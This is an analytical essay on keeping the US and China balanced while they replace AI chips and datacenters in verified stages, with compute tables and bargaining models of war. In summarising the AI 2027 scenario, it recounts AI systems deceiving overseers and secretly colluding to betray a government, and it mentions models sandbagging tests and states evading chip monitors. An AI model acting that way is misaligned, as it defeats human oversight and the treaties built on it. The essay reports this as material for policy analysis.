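# Keeping rival states militarily balanced while they replace AI chips, datacenters and chip factories in stages

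## Why rival states might replace their AI hardware together

Several proposals for an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have rival states, chiefly the United States and China, replace or relocate their AI hardware so that each could check how the other uses it. This would take months or years, and the two sides would do it as a staged transition, finishing and checking each agreed step before starting the next. The staging matters because a state that has given up some of its old hardware while its rival still has all of its own may be weaker for a time, and the rival could exploit that. No two states have tried this, and few people have written about it in detail.

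### Chips, datacenters and factories

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic inside AI models, mostly multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. Chip factories, or fabs, make these processors by etching circuits into silicon wafers, and other plants then join them to fast memory. Companies install the finished chips by the thousand in datacenters, buildings with the electricity, cooling and high-speed links that let many chips work on one job. Datacenters can't run AI models without chips, and a state without access to a chip factory can't replace its old ones.

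Compute is the usual word for the processing power that all this yields. Analysts add up the compute of different chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the compute of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts a chip to this unit by dividing its peak operations per second, at 8-bit precision, by the H100's. The result leaves out memory, networking and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in those respects.

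AI chips, datacenters and chip factories take different amounts of time to replace. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the time from project approval to running chips at 24 months for a typical large datacenter in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site at Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. In China, buildings at an Inner Mongolia campus that Huawei supplies with chips have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, according to *Huawei Horinger*, a file by the research group Epoch AI.

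Most of that time goes into the building and its power supply. The chips are installed last, and Epoch AI allows only three months for filling a finished building at Horinger with servers. Replacing the chips in a working datacenter could therefore be much faster than building a new one, provided the new chips exist. Making those chips requires factories that take several years to build and that only a handful of companies can run at the leading edge.

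Chips also age faster than the buildings around them. A chip usually lasts operators about four to six years, while the Carnegie model assumes twelve years of revenue from a datacenter. Companies also switch to new chips quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, already brought in most of the company's AI revenue, and that the H100's share had dropped below a tenth. A treaty would thus set the order and conditions of replacements that companies would make anyway. It would also make many of them happen sooner, at great expense, because computing equipment makes up the large majority of the cost of building a datacenter. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger alone at $6.4 billion.

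### Why replace hardware that works

Outsiders cannot tell what existing AI chips are doing. Epoch AI's analysts work from satellite images, and they judged one Horinger building operational partly because spinning cooling fans had left coloured smears in the pictures. Such images can show that a building is drawing power and shedding heat, but not whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions, designing weapons or training a model that an agreement forbids. Legacy chips, which are those made before any agreement, have no built-in way for a suspicious foreign government to verify their use. Monitored chips would make this possible, either through features in the chip itself or through an attached device such as the flexHEG, a proposed tamper-protected processor that checks or enforces rules on a chip's use.

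*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities, compares the alternatives in an appendix. Spies and satellites might catch a large forbidden training run, but a state could hide one on a well-guarded server. Turning off all the chips would be the easiest rule to verify, since inspectors need only confirm that the machines are off, but it would also be the most expensive to follow. Better lie detectors might help if they worked, but few politicians would welcome them. The remaining option is to monitor the hardware. Each side would register its advanced chips with the other, help design the monitoring devices, supervise their installation and send inspectors to look for tampering. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect both sides to keep some secret datacenters despite any agreement. They think this is tolerable because a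 hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do AI research only about 5% as fast.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) disputes that new hardware is necessary. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to the machines and read-only access to messages, code and records of every computing job. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, so the tools exist. The paper answers the objection that this would expose trade secrets by arguing that determined states can already steal them.

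That answer is more persuasive for commercial laboratories than for military datacenters. The latter's secrets include war plans, and neither government is likely to let a rival's officials read the logs. Such inspection also lasts only as long as the host tolerates it. Choussat and Khoja themselves treat it as a way to gain years to develop more sophisticated verification, so it is a plausible first step but does not weaken the case for monitored chips.

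### The tandem upgrade in *AI 2027*

The idea that two rivals might upgrade together appears in one short passage of *AI 2027*. It comes from the slowdown ending, one of the scenario's two endings, in which the committee overseeing the leading American AI company votes to slow down after signs that its best model is deceiving people. By mid-2028 in this ending, both rivals have growing robot armies and AI systems far more capable than any human, and in July they strike a deal.

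Under the heading "August 2028: Treaty Verification", Kokotajlo and colleagues describe chip factories converting to make tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI systems. Each country then upgrades its datacenters gradually, with both timed to finish together, "so that neither side could get an advantage by reneging". The process takes several months. In a note, they add that the two sides can replace their most important chips first, so that each soon has much to lose by breaking the deal. By October the new chips are a sizeable minority of the total and the treaty is holding.

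The passage does not give the size of the steps or explain how the two sides would match them, and it assumes that factories can produce the new chips almost immediately. It also does not address the gap in compute between the two sides. In the scenario, the American project has five times the compute of its Chinese rival, so if both countries started and finished together, they would be replacing very different numbers of chips each month.

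An appendix explains why Kokotajlo and colleagues think a partly finished replacement would be safe. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it must fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs treaty-abiding AI and all of its adversary's infrastructure. If each side began with 100 units of compute, the defector would have 70 units against 130. This calculation depends on the new chips running an AI that sides with the treaty in a conflict. The monitored chips that engineers propose today would only report forbidden work or block it. If they only report it, a state that openly breaks the agreement still has all 100 of its units, and its rival gains only a warning.

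Another reason for caution about using the passage as a model is that the treaty in the slowdown ending is a decoy. The Chinese AI has secretly offered to betray its own government, and the two AI systems settle the real terms between themselves. The new chips enforce that private bargain as well as the public one. In the scenario's other ending, the race ending, both countries also replace chips ceremonially, but without matched steps, and the whole arrangement is a sham that ends in human extinction. Kokotajlo and colleagues present both endings as forecasts and say they recommend neither. Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026 that their group, the AI Futures Project, now calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. That plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has its own sequence for replacing chips.

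### How much compute each side has

The United States has far more of everything such an exchange would cover. By the Carnegie estimate, it hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the total.

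China's share is harder to pin down because nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that China would own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. That would be at most about 4% of the world total, well below the 12% that *AI 2027* imagined for China in mid-2026. But Chinese companies can also rent American chips over the internet, and King reckons that renting even a modest share of the American cloud could raise the compute available to China by more than 60%, from 5 units to about 8 for every 100 that Americans own.

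In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Horinger, one of the largest AI datacenters in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has some 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Horinger is about as big as the world's largest AI datacenter was in August 2024, a Google site at Papillion with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders. The largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI does not expect Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents until early 2028.

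The 7% compares the two countries' biggest sites, not their total computing power. Horinger contains about 0.5% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026, and China has many other sites, including another Huawei campus at Wuhu. A country can spread its chips over dozens of medium-sized datacenters and still have a large total. The size of its biggest site indicates how large a model it could conveniently train in one place. An agreement on replacing hardware would need the national totals, site by site, which outsiders know least about. ChinaTalk could only express hope that the American government secretly keeps a credible estimate for China.

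The figures are rough, but they show that a joint replacement would be far from symmetrical. If the United States has twenty times as many chips as China (in H100-equivalents) and both countries are to finish on the same day, American operators must replace twenty chips for every one that Chinese operators replace.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Pressure for some kind of agreement has come from inside the AI industry. On July 28, 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Choussat and Khoja report that the signatories asked the American government to support work with other countries on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message. The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown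 possible, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

The two governments have since set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents, both agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word except that the American one says "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese one says "AI". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).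 Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent gave the most specific account of the results a day later, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The two governments have announced no way to check this pledge about conduct, and none of their announced measures involves counting, inspecting or replacing chips.

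Trade policy is separating the American and Chinese AI hardware industries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas datacenters that Chinese companies rent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is still the H200, a second-tier model, and Bessent said few orders were coming in because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", a view that suits his government's policy. If the split continues, the replacement chips for a joint transition would come from two separate supply chains, and each side would have to check chips that its rival had designed and made. Trump and Xi still have tariffs to settle,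 and are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

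## What it means for two states to stay balanced

A treaty for replacing AI hardware in stages would almost certainly commit the two sides to staying balanced until the work was done. "Balanced" has at least four meanings, and a state could honour the treaty in one sense while violating it in another.

Equal capability means both states have the same amount of whatever the agreement counts, such as compute, trained models or drones. A constant ratio means the state with less stays behind its rival by the same proportion. No decisive edge means neither state can impose its will on the other without unacceptable losses, however unequal they are. Security no worse than before means neither state is more exposed to attack or coercion than it was when the agreement began. The disarmament principles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1961 come closest to the last of these.

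### When both sides double

Suppose state A has 100 units of compute and state B has 40, and both double, to 200 and 80. B still has 40% of A's compute, so the ratio is constant, but the states remain unequal and the gap between them has grown from 60 units to 120.

Whether the wider gap gives A a decisive edge depends on how compute turns into power. If A's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of the combined compute, it is 71% both before and after the doubling. If the chance depends on the size of the gap instead, it rises. For example, if A's odds of winning are e^(gap/60), a simple formula with made-up numbers, its chance goes from 73% to 88%. The ratio seems to be the better guide when the two sides' efforts cancel out, as when one side's patching offsets the other's hacking. The gap seems better when a state can use its surplus for something new. After the doubling, A could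 match all 80 of B's units and still have 120 left for a project that B could not copy.

The doubling can make both states less secure. If extra compute helps attackers more than defenders, each state can do the other more harm than before, even though neither has gained on its rival. The doubling can also improve security despite widening the gap. If B needs 60 units to protect its military networks from intrusion, it has enough only after the doubling. The doubling therefore keeps the ratio constant without making the states equal, but compute totals alone can't show whether they are balanced in the two senses that governments care about most.

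Doubling is a realistic example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to a total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, it doubles about every seven months. If both countries' compute grew at the global rate during a year-long replacement, the gap between them would more than triple while the ratio stayed the same.

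In practice the ratio is also changing. The policy paper *2028* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Analysts also disagree about the current ratio. An essay in Foreign Affairs puts American firms' share of global AI compute at roughly 70% and Chinese firms' share at about 10%, a ratio of 0.14, whereas King's projection for 2026 implies a ratio of less than 0.05. Two governments that wanted to freeze the ratio would first have to agree on its current value, and these estimates differ roughly threefold.

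### Operating and breakout capability

The balance between two states depends on their operating capability while an agreement holds, and on their breakout capability if it fails. Operating capability is the military and economic power that each state draws from its compute within the rules, and breakout capability is the power it could draw by breaking them. A staged replacement can change one without changing the other.

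Go back to A with 100 units and B with 40. A has now replaced 75% of its legacy chips and B 50%, which leaves A with 25 unmonitored units and B with 20. Both states still run all their chips, so if the new ones are as fast as the old, the operating ratio is still 0.40. But if the new chips refuse forbidden work, each state could bring only its unmonitored chips to a race outside the rules, and there the ratio is 0.80. Other assumptions about the new chips give very different results at the same point in the replacement:

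| What the new chips are like | Capability | A | B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the old ones | Operating | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Twice as fast as the old ones | Operating | 175 | 60 | 0.34 |
| They report forbidden work but do not block it | Breakout | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| They block forbidden work | Breakout | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| They block it, but B has secretly unlocked its own | Breakout | 25 | 40 | 1.60 |

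Faster chips favour A here because it has replaced a larger share of its stock. The real shift could be bigger, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in compute per gigabyte of chip memory to grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028. Chips that only report forbidden work still limit secret cheating to the unmonitored stock.

The case in which B has unlocked its chips comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a study of how flexHEGs could serve international security. They consider a state that secretly finds a flaw that lets it free a very large number of chips from their rules. If any change to the rules needs every party's signature, that state can also refuse to sign and keep its rival's chips locked. This is one reason Aarne and Petrie think agreements whose chips only verify compliance would probably be more stable than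 agreements whose chips enforce it. Under verification alone, the rival can drop the rules as soon as it detects the cheating.

A would have reason to dislike a breakout ratio of 0.80, because it leads by 60 units within the rules but would lead by only 5 if both states left the agreement the next day. If both had replaced the same percentage of their chips, the breakout ratio would have stayed at 0.40. B might answer that 0.80 is the closest the two have ever been to balance.

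As a replacement nears its end, the breakout ratio depends increasingly on undeclared chips. Suppose both sides have replaced every declared chip, but A has hidden one unit and B two. B now has twice A's breakout capability, although the operating ratio is still around 0.40. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, calls computing power whose use nobody has accounted for "dark compute", and suggests that verification could reduce it to acceptable levels (see his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). At such levels the absolute amount would matter more than the ratio, because three hidden units out of an original 140 may be too few for either side to use decisively.

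### From compute to military power

Counting compute is useful only if compute tracks military power. Several links connect the two, and all of them are loose.

Compute matters most for training the best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the top models, they attribute 80–90% of the differences in performance to compute, which grew by a factor of roughly 5,000 over the period. Among smaller models the link is much weaker. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of a unit of compute as others, and two models from a single developer could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a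 factor of 50. An army that only needs a competent model for sorting drone footage may therefore need very little compute to train one.

The weaker state could also copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that America's adversaries can extract the logic of publicly released models this way without breaking into any Pentagon system. Anthropic says the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that Chinese developers have stayed that close through distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these developers and lobbies for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. If the explanation is even partly right, the weaker side's models are better than its compute would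 suggest.

A state also needs compute to run its models. If A and B had the same model, A could run two and a half times as many copies as B. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson argues that even when China has models as good as the best American ones of spring 2026, it will lack the computing power to use them in cyberattacks on the scale the United States could. Extra copies are valuable for work that divides easily, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws, but add less to a task like deciding whether to attack.

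National totals are also a poor measure of how much compute a government could use. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Much of the rest presumably serves ordinary customers, and it adds to military power only if the government can commandeer it. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, so a unit of compute on those chips is probably less useful to its owner than the same unit on American ones.

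Better algorithms let a state do more with the chips it has, which a treaty that counts chips would not measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates from Meta's LLaMA models that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about fivefold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from two to ten. At the central rate, B could match A's 100 units with its 40 if its algorithms were about seven months ahead. It would need a lead of about sixteen months at the twofold rate, or five months at the tenfold rate.

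But algorithms do not necessarily help the weaker side. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023, a period for which an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. At small scales, the paper could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remainder seems to come from algorithms whose benefits grow with the amount of compute used. If A and B adopt the same algorithm, A probably gains more from it, so even sharing ideas freely would not keep the two in proportion. This finding also casts doubt on the fivefold estimate, which assumes the same rate of progress at every scale. Anthropic adds that discovering algorithms takes many experiments, which also use compute.

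The military effects of new models have appeared fastest in cyber operations. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Ferguson recounts that it found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and combined several flaws in the core of Linux into a way to take full control of a machine. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), officials at the National Security Agency argued that patching the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without the model, and its potential for breaking into well-protected foreign networks was being tested.

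Such a lead could appear and vanish within a single hardware replacement. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months, and Ferguson thought in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have done so. A state can also attack with compute it does not own, as Chinese state-sponsored hackers did when they used Anthropic's Claude.

A state with advanced AI chips still has to manufacture its weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, imagines an AI that produces a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories, set up production and make thousands of small decisions on which they disagree. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 illustrates this. The Pentagon says it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with AI helping to find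 them. In Ferguson's account, the pace of the strikes also ran down American stocks of some weapons that will take many months to replace, while Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's part in the campaign.

Armed forces must also adopt what the companies invent, and opinions differ on how long this takes. Anthropic says that China's government can field a new capability in weeks, and that its army is already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. American experience is mixed. Maven, the data and targeting system Palantir built for the Pentagon, had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and may now have 50,000. But in mid-July 2026 the Air Force told its contractors to strip Anthropic's products from weapons software by September 1, after a feud over the limits Anthropic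 wanted to place on military use. Within a month the contractors learned they could ignore the order for now. A government may host the best AI company in the world and still be unable to agree terms with it. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that such companies have most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses.

*China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Ng, 2026) reports a finding by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that China's military gap with the United States is the smallest since 2018. The United States still leads, but having far more AI compute throughout the recent part of that period evidently did not stop the gap from narrowing. Compute may still matter militarily, since its effects may take years to reach ships and missiles. During a replacement that lasts months, a shift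 in compute would probably affect cyber operations first and would hardly change the number of weapons on either side.

### Whether AI can give a decisive edge

Fearon doubts that AI will let any state dominate a nuclear-armed rival. A state could do so with either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He considers both very unlikely, even for an AI far beyond human ability.

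A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superb AI could not calculate the chance of success with any confidence. The defender can easily make the problem harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or choosing its moves at random. A missile shield would face similar difficulties and would not stop weapons that arrive by other routes. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

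If this is right, the size of each side's forces matters less than the word "balance" implies. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before such weapons existed, he writes, the stronger side tended to win conflicts between major powers. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can therefore win even if the other side has more tanks or chips.

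Others expect AI to be more disruptive. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state that is ahead in AI could use it to improve its AI faster, until other states have no practical way to catch up. The resulting technologies might undermine nuclear and conventional deterrents. Ferguson compares the American lead in cyber-capable models to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Segal is less certain. He thinks superintelligence would transform geopolitics and could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving with scale, but he notes that other researchers are sceptical.

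Much of the disagreement is about time. Fearon argues that the defender wins by adapting, but he grants that delays could matter. He says that if one side could suddenly secure its own networks and disable its opponent's, this could greatly help its conventional forces in the short run, though he does not know whether that is realistic. He also accepts that AI-assisted targeting could help a state seize disputed territory, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. His argument is persuasive against the idea that a lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another, but it is much less reassuring for a government worried about losing Taiwan or about months of crippled networks.

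These views imply different standards for a hardware replacement. If only nuclear disarmament or conquest counts as decisive, the compute ratio could swing widely without giving anyone a decisive edge, so the stages could be large. If a few months of superiority in cyberspace is enough, the stages would have to be much smaller. What states believe about the advantage also matters. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises on how the American government might respond to very advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* reports that participants who thought the first state to get it would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive action.

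### Seven ways to hold the balance

Aarne and Petrie list seven "balance of power guarantees", meant to prevent AI from significantly shifting power among major states. The table shows what each guarantee would keep balanced. Its last column lists gaps, including some that they point out and some that follow from their descriptions.

| Guarantee | What it holds level | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
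| Caps on training inputs, such as model size, data and total computation | The scale of training | Better algorithms, and compute spent on AI that discovers them |
| Caps on total datacenter compute | The stock of working chips | Better algorithms, and the choice of what to run |
| Caps on measured capabilities | The ability of the best models | How many copies each state can run |
| Shared access to leading models | The quality of models available to each side | Compute for running them, and skill in using them |
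| Mutual vetoes | Each side's power to hold up the other's AI work | Capabilities themselves, unless someone uses the veto |
| A joint project for all frontier development | Access to the newest models | National compute, industry and armed forces |
| Caps on military forces | Numbers of weapons such as drones | AI progress, economic growth and cyber operations |

Caps on training inputs, which look like the simplest option, leave part of the feedback intact. A state with more compute can use the surplus to run AI researchers that find better algorithms, and then train stronger models with the same permitted inputs. Capping total compute would slow this. Capping measured capabilities would address the problem more directly, but it would require tests that neither side could cheat on, for instance by training a model to underperform when it recognises a test. Aarne and Petrie consider such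 tests technically very difficult.

Sharing models raises the question of who moves first. A flexHEG could block a new model from running until the model's owner had shared it, but this would seem to need a trusted third party, like an escrow agent who holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. Aarne and Petrie think it more likely that states would expect each other to share, perhaps at a market price. The recipient could run the model privately on its own flexHEG-equipped chips, but could not remove the model's safeguards or extract its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The supplier could not take the model back. Sharing would keep the two states' models equal in quality, but A could still run two and a half times as many copies as B.

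A veto would give a lagging state leverage to make the leader slow down or share, and Aarne and Petrie expect the threat of a veto to matter more than its use. They consider a joint project politically demanding at present, although one might grow out of sharing or vetoes. Limits on armed forces would work only if a state had to build large numbers of new weapons before better AI gave it a military advantage. But a state might gain that advantage without building new weapons, through better strategy, hacking or persuasion, or by converting civilian drones to military use.

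The level of a cap matters as much as what it limits, so the same type of guarantee can serve different meanings of balance. If A and B both accept a limit of 100 units, A must stop growing while B may catch up, and they could end with equal capability. If each accepts its current total as its limit, the ratio stays at 0.40 indefinitely. B would presumably ask for the common limit, and A for the separate ones.

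The guarantees would also become available at different times. FlexHEGs can verify a cap on training only for the chips that have them, so halfway through a replacement either side could still train a forbidden model on its legacy chips. Caps on total compute and on armed forces do not need flexHEGs. Aarne and Petrie think tracking the chip supply chain would be enough to enforce a compute cap, and inspectors have long experience counting weapons. A transition could begin under these two caps and add the other guarantees as monitored chips became common.

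### Letting the balance shift

Aarne and Petrie also describe "sovereignty guarantees", which would let one state pull ahead as long as it did not threaten the others' security. In the doubling example, A could keep or widen its 120-unit lead as long as B could still deter an attack. These guarantees would allow unequal capability and a changing ratio, but are meant to prevent either state from gaining a decisive edge.

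One version is a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. For known threats such as advanced missile defence, the treaty that limited American and Soviet defences from 1972 to 2002 is a precedent. Unforeseen technologies are a much bigger problem, because checking that nobody was working on them would eventually require monitoring a country's entire research system. That might be more practical if most research came to run on flexHEG-equipped chips, but it would be very intrusive.

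In another version, states promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack, which would also protect states without nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie imagine autonomous drones whose AI refuses to take part in offensive operations, with flexHEGs to prove it. They rank this among their most speculative ideas. The line between attack and defence is also unclear, since a state might call a strike on an enemy's missile launchers defensive.

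A leading state would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep most of the benefits of its lead. Anthropic, for example, wants the United States to lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months over China, which a sovereignty guarantee would permit and most balance-of-power guarantees would not. If Fearon is right that AI can hardly undo a nuclear deterrent, the leading state also gives up little by agreeing not to try to undo its rival's.

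By the time an unforeseen technology appears, B may be so far behind in wealth and technology that it can no longer insist on anything. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. Ferguson applies much the same reasoning to China. He writes that the Soviet Union put off arms limitation until it had caught up with the United States, but that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind.

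## Why a temporary advantage can break the deal or start a war

A state that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to act while it still has some. It may negotiate early, as Ferguson thinks China should, but it may also fight early or refuse an agreement that would weaken it. In what political scientists call a commitment problem, a bargain fails because a state that will be stronger later cannot make a binding promise not to use that strength. Replacing AI hardware in stages could create this problem at every step, because each step at least briefly changes what each side could do to the other.

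### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is always some division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why sensible governments sometimes fail to agree on one. He answers that they may hide their strength and bluff, or may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. The second problem can lead to war even when each side knows the other's strength and motives perfectly.

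Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, builds the argument on four premises about two sides that are dividing a continuing flow of benefits, such as the income from a territory:

- Neither side can bind itself to a future division, because no court or police force stands above them.
- Each can use some form of power to lock in an expected share.
- Using that power destroys part of the benefits.
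- The share that each could lock in changes over time.

If military power shifts far enough and fast enough, the bargain collapses. The side that is weak today would promise its rival generous terms for years to come in exchange for peace. But once it is strong, it will do better by breaking that promise. The rival foresees this, so it attacks while it can still win.

All four premises apply to a joint hardware replacement. Nobody could force the United States or China to honour the agreement. Either could attack, or leave the agreement and race ahead. Both courses would bring losses, and each batch of replaced chips would change how much a state could gain by attacking or leaving.

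A declining state can have a motive for war even if it does not expect its rival to attack. Fearon argues that it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. In 1914 the growth of Russia's army alarmed German leaders. Russia might have promised not to press too hard in the Balkans, but he thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims that this fear made Germany much more willing to risk a war, though not that it caused the First World War by itself. He also quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who went further and held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

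### How large a shift is safe

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 per year, and B's chance of winning a war is about to fall from p to q and stay there. War reduces each side's benefit by c per year. The discount factor, d, is the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives a year later, so at d = 0.9 next year's benefits count 10% less than this year's. If we scale the total so that holding the whole prize forever is worth 1, the current year accounts for 1 − d and all later years for d.

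If B fights now, it can expect p − c. If it waits, the most that A can offer it this year is the whole prize, which is worth 1 − d. From next year A is stronger and will offer B only just enough to keep it from fighting, which is q − c. B therefore keeps the peace if

p − c ≤ (1 − d) + d(q − c).

This is Fearon's condition in different notation, and it assumes that A dictates the terms after the shift. Powell derives a more general test that does not depend on who makes the offers. Once A is stronger, it will reject any deal worth less to it than fighting, which is worth (1 − q) − c. That leaves B at most q + c, so the last term becomes d(q + c). If B would still do better by fighting before the shift, no bargain can prevent war.

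With c = 0.05, d = 0.9 and p = 0.40, the two tests give these results:

| B's chance falls from 0.40 to | Value to B of fighting now | Value of waiting if A dictates later terms | Value of waiting if B gets the best later terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.379 | 0.469 | Peace |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 | War if A dictates terms |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.235 | 0.325 | War |

If A can dictate terms afterwards, the largest safe fall is about 7 percentage points. If B can still bargain well, the limit rises to about 17. A fall of four points is therefore safe in either case, while a fall of 15 leads to war if A dictates terms but may not if B can bargain well. This is the formal case for replacing hardware in small steps.

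But small steps that follow each other quickly are no safer than a large one. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Suppose B's chance of winning falls from 0.40 to 0.20 over a year, in twelve monthly steps of less than two percentage points each. Even if A lets B have the whole prize all year, B ends the year as weak as it would be after a single large fall. Waiting is still worth at most 0.325 to B, and fighting is still worth 0.35. Dividing the fall into steps helps only if something slows or reverses it.

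### When the advantage is temporary

In a matched replacement, B becomes weaker when it shuts down a batch of legacy chips, but it should recover once its new chips are running. Until then, A has an advantage that it knows it will soon lose, so A becomes the declining state.

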